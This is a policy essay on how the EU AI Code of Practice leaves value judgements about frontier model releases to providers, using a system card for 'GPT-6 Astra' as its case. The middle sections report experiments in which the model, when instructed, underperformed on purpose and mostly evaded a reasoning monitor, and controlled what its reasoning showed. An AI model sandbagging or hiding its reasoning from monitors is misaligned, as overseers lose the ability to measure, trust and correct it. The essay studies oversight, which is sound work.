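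Defenders could also say that the AI Office can reject a bad justification. The Code supports this argument, because signatories agree to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. A company would not persuade the Office to accept a model that gave anyone working instructions for causing a pandemic. But an official would then be deciding what is safe enough for one model, in a private exchange with one company, because the rules on which the public commented do not settle that question.

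It is reasonable for the Code to give providers discretion, because the science of measuring these risks is young and a numerical limit written in 2025 might have been useless a year later. But this does not justify leaving outsiders unable to see how providers use that discretion.

### Did the people affected have an effective voice?

Providers had better access to the Chairs than civil society did, and the Plenary had no scheduled chance to comment in writing on the final text. A defender of this process can fairly reply that no law gives everyone equal influence, and that an elected Parliament adopted the AI Act itself.

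That reply works for the duties in the Act, but Parliament did not set an acceptable level of risk either. Even if everyone had had an equal say in the drafting, the public would have helped decide whether risk tiers must be measurable, but not where a particular company sets them.

The Code does mention public involvement at a later stage. Under Measure 3.1, a provider gathers general information about a risk, using methods that may include lay interviews and "community consultations". Measure 3.5 lists frequent dialogue with affected stakeholders as a way to monitor a model after release. A provider that used these methods well could learn how people experience its model. But they are only examples, and a provider may rely on web searches and software logs instead.

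Evidence from the wider industry gives little reason to expect much from voluntary consultation. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compared 56 guidance documents with the practice of 130 AI practitioners, using a survey of all 130 and interviews with ten of them. The guidance recommended involving stakeholders to rebalance power, anticipate risks and allow public scrutiny, among other aims. In practice, companies mostly involved stakeholders for commercial reasons, such as making a product more valuable to customers or complying with the law. Most participants came from an online panel, so the results may not describe the few companies that build the most capable models.

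### Is applying the Code a technical matter?

OpenAI, a signatory of the Code, released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows in unusual detail how a provider gets from test results to a release. The AI Office may have received a fuller justification in the Model Report, which is a separate document. The card's risk levels come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own policy on severe harms, and may differ from the tiers OpenAI uses under the Code.

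| Question | What the Code settles | What OpenAI decided for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Which tests to run | They must be state of the art and suit the risk | Which tests to use, and which to retire |
| Where serious danger begins | Tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities | What "High" and "Critical" mean, and which test scores point to them |
| What a refusal means in a capability test | The provider must explain how it drew out the model's abilities, and allow for tests that fail to do so | A refusal counts as a success |
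| How much harder the model's reasoning may become to monitor | The AI Office should hear of changes that affect safeguards, such as less legible reasoning | The loss was acceptable for this release |
| Whether to release | Only if the provider finds the risks acceptable | Yes, with additional safeguards |

#### Counting refusals as successes

OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests. This makes their capabilities harder to test, because a refusal does not show whether the model could have answered correctly. OpenAI therefore counts refusals as successes in its biological tests.

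The choice mattered most in a set of 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical know-how involved in creating a biological threat. Astra scored 38 out of 60 (63.33%), well below the 80% threshold, which OpenAI based on the answers most experts gave. When OpenAI counted refusals and evasive safe answers as successes, the score rose by 16 questions to 54 (90.00%), which took Astra over the threshold.

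The adjustment also affected the overall result. OpenAI reports that Astra exceeded the thresholds on three of the four tests for its "High" level, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. Without the adjustment, Astra would have exceeded the thresholds on two at most. OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution.

Martino Lena uses this example to argue that providers present value judgements as technical method. Counting refusals as successes reflects a preference for overestimating a dangerous ability rather than missing it. She considers the choice defensible but objects that nothing in the card distinguishes it from a technical one. Her objection is a little harsh, because OpenAI does explain that it wants to avoid underestimating its models. The choice is also cautious, so a public consultation seems unlikely to produce a better one.

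A specialist might still ask OpenAI to run the same test on a version of the model without refusal training, which would replace an assumption with a measurement. The adjustment also makes progress harder to follow, since Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests. OpenAI attributes the largest jumps in the scores mostly to safety training, not to new abilities.

The choice of tests deserves at least as much attention. OpenAI had previously used three tests for its "Critical" biological level, which covers helping experts develop new threats. With Astra, it retired two of them and introduced three new ones. Astra stayed below the Critical threshold on all four. OpenAI believes the new tests are more informative, and it published the results of the retired ones a final time. It may well be right, but a company that changes its tests and reports in the same document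 that its model passed should expect someone to check the new tests.

#### Releasing a model that is harder to monitor

Astra writes out its reasoning before it answers, and OpenAI uses a second model to check that text for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI found that this check works less well for Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra's reasoning is shorter and less informative.

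Astra is also much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave the models problems with instructions about how to reason, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens (roughly, word fragments) long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar gap in its own test, 93% against 48%.

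This control could help a model hide deliberate failure. In another experiment, OpenAI told both models to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably". This also weakens the evidence from the biological tests, because a low score is reassuring only if the model did not underperform deliberately.

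OpenAI had reasons to release Astra anyway. In most of these experiments, the company had instructed the model to misbehave, so the results mainly show its ability to misbehave rather than its tendency to. Monitors with access to both the model's actions and its reasoning caught nearly all the sabotage in one set of tests. Astra also stayed within its authorised limits better than its predecessor. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, it received about half as many flags as its predecessor for more serious misaligned behaviour.

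OpenAI promised not to accept further loss of monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that the model is well behaved, and it planned to share more about its approach in the following months. Martino Lena overstates this promise by writing that OpenAI claims it will accept no further loss.

More research would help OpenAI with this decision, but someone would still have to weigh the benefits of a more capable and apparently better-behaved model against the loss of one way to catch it when it misbehaves. An engineer knows more than a nurse or a teacher about how monitors work, but has no special authority on how much of this risk other people should bear.

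These decisions may not all need a public debate. Experts often make value judgements, for example when a regulator decides which side effects are tolerable in a cancer drug. Deciding how much to test a model also involves a value judgement. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) announces a paper, co-authored by the AI Office, on how evaluations can provide meaningful information about risks without imposing an excessive burden. Research can estimate what another month of tests would reveal, but someone must still decide whether the answer is worth a month's work. However, the company that sells Astra made the final decision about the model itself, whereas a public authority does so for a drug.

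### Can the AI Office check the application?

The AI Office has the legal powers to check, but it may not have enough staff to use them. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members* reports that the Commission's Henna Virkkunen told a member of Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit. Most had technical backgrounds, especially in cybersecurity. The Chairs had called for a safety unit of 100.

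Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributes the Office's hiring problems to low pay, slow procedures and pressure to recruit from all the member states. It reports that the safety unit had no head at the time and that the Office had well over 100 responsibilities.

The Office can partly make up for this by buying in expertise. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* that the Office had chosen it to lead work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. This is a sensible response to a shortage of biologists among officials with cybersecurity backgrounds. A regulator can also closely examine the most doubtful claim in a Model Report instead of repeating every test.

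Some governments are not convinced this is enough. In a letter before a meeting of EU leaders on AI, Finland and Estonia wrote that Europe needed an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție*, a Romanian report based on Politico's reading of the letter, does not indicate whether they wanted this capacity inside the AI Office.

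Hiring would not solve the whole problem, because the Office largely checks providers against criteria the providers wrote themselves. It can find that OpenAI broke its own rules, or that the rules were badly justified. If the Office accepts the rules, nobody outside learns why, so the public could hardly tell an unusually strict Office from an unusually lenient one until something went wrong.

### Reasons to keep the documents closed

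None of this shows that providers should publish their Model Reports in full. There are five serious reasons not to, and they apply to different kinds of scrutiny.

The most serious risk of publication is misuse. Someone who wants to steal a model or get around its refusals could use the details of safeguards and security in its Model Report almost as a set of instructions. Publishing test questions would also spoil them, since later models could learn the answers in training. OpenAI and its partner have kept the 60 biological questions private, so the results are still informative.

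This rules out publishing the full text, but it doesn't rule out showing it to experts with security clearance or publishing a redacted version. Revealing that OpenAI counts refusals as successes wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. OpenAI has even published an abridged and redacted example in which Astra followed instructions to evade a monitor.

Trade secrets, such as training methods and future plans, justify withholding other passages. Editors can remove these more easily than the dangerous material because most are in separate parts of the report. Experts can read the removed passages under a duty of confidentiality, as the AI Office does.

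Delay is a stronger objection than it first appears. Astra's system card already covered two further models by 22 September and a new agent product by 29 September. A 30-day comment period that began with Astra's release would still have been running. Delay can also have a cost in safety, if the new model is safer than the one people are using. OpenAI reports that resistance to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. On that test, the share of successful attacks fell by a factor of about 18:

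(100 − 96.23) ÷ (100 − 99.79) = 3.77 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 18.

But delay is an argument against scrutiny only if the scrutiny has to finish before release. A provider could publish its reasons on the day it releases a model, and critics could respond in time for the next update of the Model Report. Their responses would come too late to stop a dangerous release, but could still affect what the provider did next.

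Few people are also qualified to comment. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, an opinion article on American plans, Hatheway (2026) argues that most researchers able to evaluate the leading models work for the companies that build them. She adds that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. An open consultation could therefore bring in many comments from people who misunderstand the tests, and the AI Office would have to read them all.

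Hatheway draws the opposite conclusion, that the shortage of experts makes society's need for independent checks greater. She is right that the shortage is no reason to exclude the experts who exist. Reading a report also takes less equipment than testing a model, so a retired virologist could spot a badly chosen threshold without access to a data centre. More people have something to contribute on the question of how much risk is acceptable.

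The last worry is that publishing reports would make them less candid. Engineers who expect a journalist to read their report may write less about their doubts, and lawyers may remove the doubts they do include. Respondents raised a similar concern during the drafting, about lawyers holding up research into systemic risks. The potential loss of candour is the best argument for keeping the full report confidential and publishing a shorter document, as the Code does where it requires a summary.

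It is hard to know how large the effect would be. In the Astra card, OpenAI openly admits that it cannot catch covert underperformance, although it knew that competitors and critics would read the card. One such admission does not show that a company would be as open if it had to publish everything, but confidentiality alone doesn't guarantee candour either.

EU food-safety law combines general rules with public consultation on individual cases. When a company applies for permission to sell a novel food, the European Food Safety Authority publishes the non-confidential version of the application and the studies behind it, and asks the public whether other relevant scientific data exist. The company can request confidentiality for details such as its manufacturing process if it shows that disclosure could cause it significant harm. Because the consultation collects evidence rather than votes,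 a few good answers are enough to make it useful. The comparison with AI is limited because a novel food needs authorisation before it goes on sale, so its maker has to wait anyway, whereas an AI provider needs no approval. A guide to a model's weak points would also be more useful to criminals than a toxicology study.

### Options between secrecy and open comment

Several existing arrangements and recent proposals would let more people examine individual models without opening every Model Report to everyone.

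| Option | Who would examine the model | What the public would see |
|---|---|---|
| External evaluators | Experts the provider selects | Whatever the evaluators or the provider publish |
| Published summaries | Anyone, but only on paper | Results and safeguards in outline |
| A public taxonomy of value judgements | The AI Office, by comparing providers' choices | The list of choices, and possibly each provider's answers |
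| EU teams inside laboratories | Experts working for the EU | Nothing, unless the rules required it |
| A public directory of results | Anyone, but only on paper | Test results that are not sensitive |

#### External evaluators and summaries

Most of the objections to publicity do not apply to external evaluators, and the Code already requires external evaluation in many cases. But the Future of Life Institute (2026) reports that these evaluators have limited access: they can typically only send a model questions and read its answers, without examining its inner workings. It cites the evaluation of OpenAI's earlier model o3 by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance) and that it had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results.

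The British institute that tested Astra had similar difficulties. It ran short of time and could not complete its tests of the model on long tasks. It found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether Astra actually did so. On long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing. The independent testing therefore left the main question about Astra's monitorability open.

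Access can also depend on the company's goodwill. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give the same institute access to its model Mythos 5.1 before release, and that a few days later it committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company. The lack of access was not necessarily a breach of the Code, which allowed Anthropic to use a different evaluator. Evaluators would be more useful if they could also read the provider's reasons for release and check whether the provider had drawn a fair conclusion from their results.

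Summaries can help outsiders scrutinise individual models. The Astra card let them find and criticise the choices described above, though they could not verify the scores. But the card is much more detailed than anything the Code clearly requires, so OpenAI could publish less next time.

#### A taxonomy of value judgements

Martino Lena proposes a way to address this gap. In the next revision of the Code, the AI Office would draw up a public list of the points in a model's life at which providers must make value judgements. The list could follow the Code's stages, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. Providers would state what they had decided at each point and on what principle. They could still decide as they liked, but the Office could compare their decisions, see which companies were outliers and ask them why.

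In one entry for Astra, OpenAI might explain that it counts refusals as successes because it would rather overestimate a dangerous ability than miss it. In another, it would have to state how much loss of monitorability it accepts, and why. Neither entry would help an attacker, reveal a trade secret or delay a release, and readers could understand both without an advanced degree.

The proposal would benefit outsiders only if the providers' answers were public, not just the list of questions. Companies might fill the entries with stock phrases, as they do in many compliance documents, though the AI Office could reduce this by publishing good and bad examples. A taxonomy also cannot show whether a test result is true, so it would complement external evaluation rather than replace it.

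#### EU teams inside laboratories

Hungary has proposed a much stronger form of scrutiny. Its science and technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, described it in December 2026, according to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026), a Hungarian news report. A Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts would join companies while they were developing and testing their most advanced models. The experts would assess the risks and could slow or stop development of a model they considered dangerous. Hungary's discussion paper from October also called for independent evaluators whom the authorities had vetted and cleared in advance, according to Calea Europeană.

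This would do the most to take the decision about acceptable risk away from the provider. Security clearance addresses concerns about misuse and trade secrets, and a team working alongside the developers need not add a separate waiting period. Tanács argued that companies' voluntary commitments are not enough. That is hard to dispute after Astra, where OpenAI chose both the limit and when to explain it.

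The practical obstacles are large. The AI Office can already restrict a model on the EU market or withdraw it, but halting one during development would probably require new legislation and, for companies that train their models in the United States, American cooperation. Tanács himself wants an international agreement. The teams would also need specialists whom the AI Office already struggles to hire. Unless the rules required the teams to publish their conclusions, the public would have to trust them as it now has to trust the AI Office.

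#### A public directory of results

On 9 November 2026, governments and seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, backed a joint call on AI safety initiated by President Emmanuel Macron. Libnanews (2026) reports that the companies agreed to provide information about known risks and to plan ways of interrupting their models. Evaluations are to cover malicious use and loss of control, and non-sensitive results are to go into a public directory. The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions.

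A directory would save researchers from searching each company's website, and gaps in it would be easy to notice. Its usefulness would depend largely on who decides what is sensitive, because a company could call any embarrassing result sensitive.

Numbers alone could also mislead. On the test of biological know-how, OpenAI could truthfully enter 63.33% or 90.00% for Astra, depending on how it counted refusals, and its own threshold lies between the two figures. If a competitor didn't count refusals as successes, its model might look safer than Astra for that reason alone. The directory would therefore need to record how each company treated refusals, the kind of choice that Martino Lena's taxonomy would make visible.
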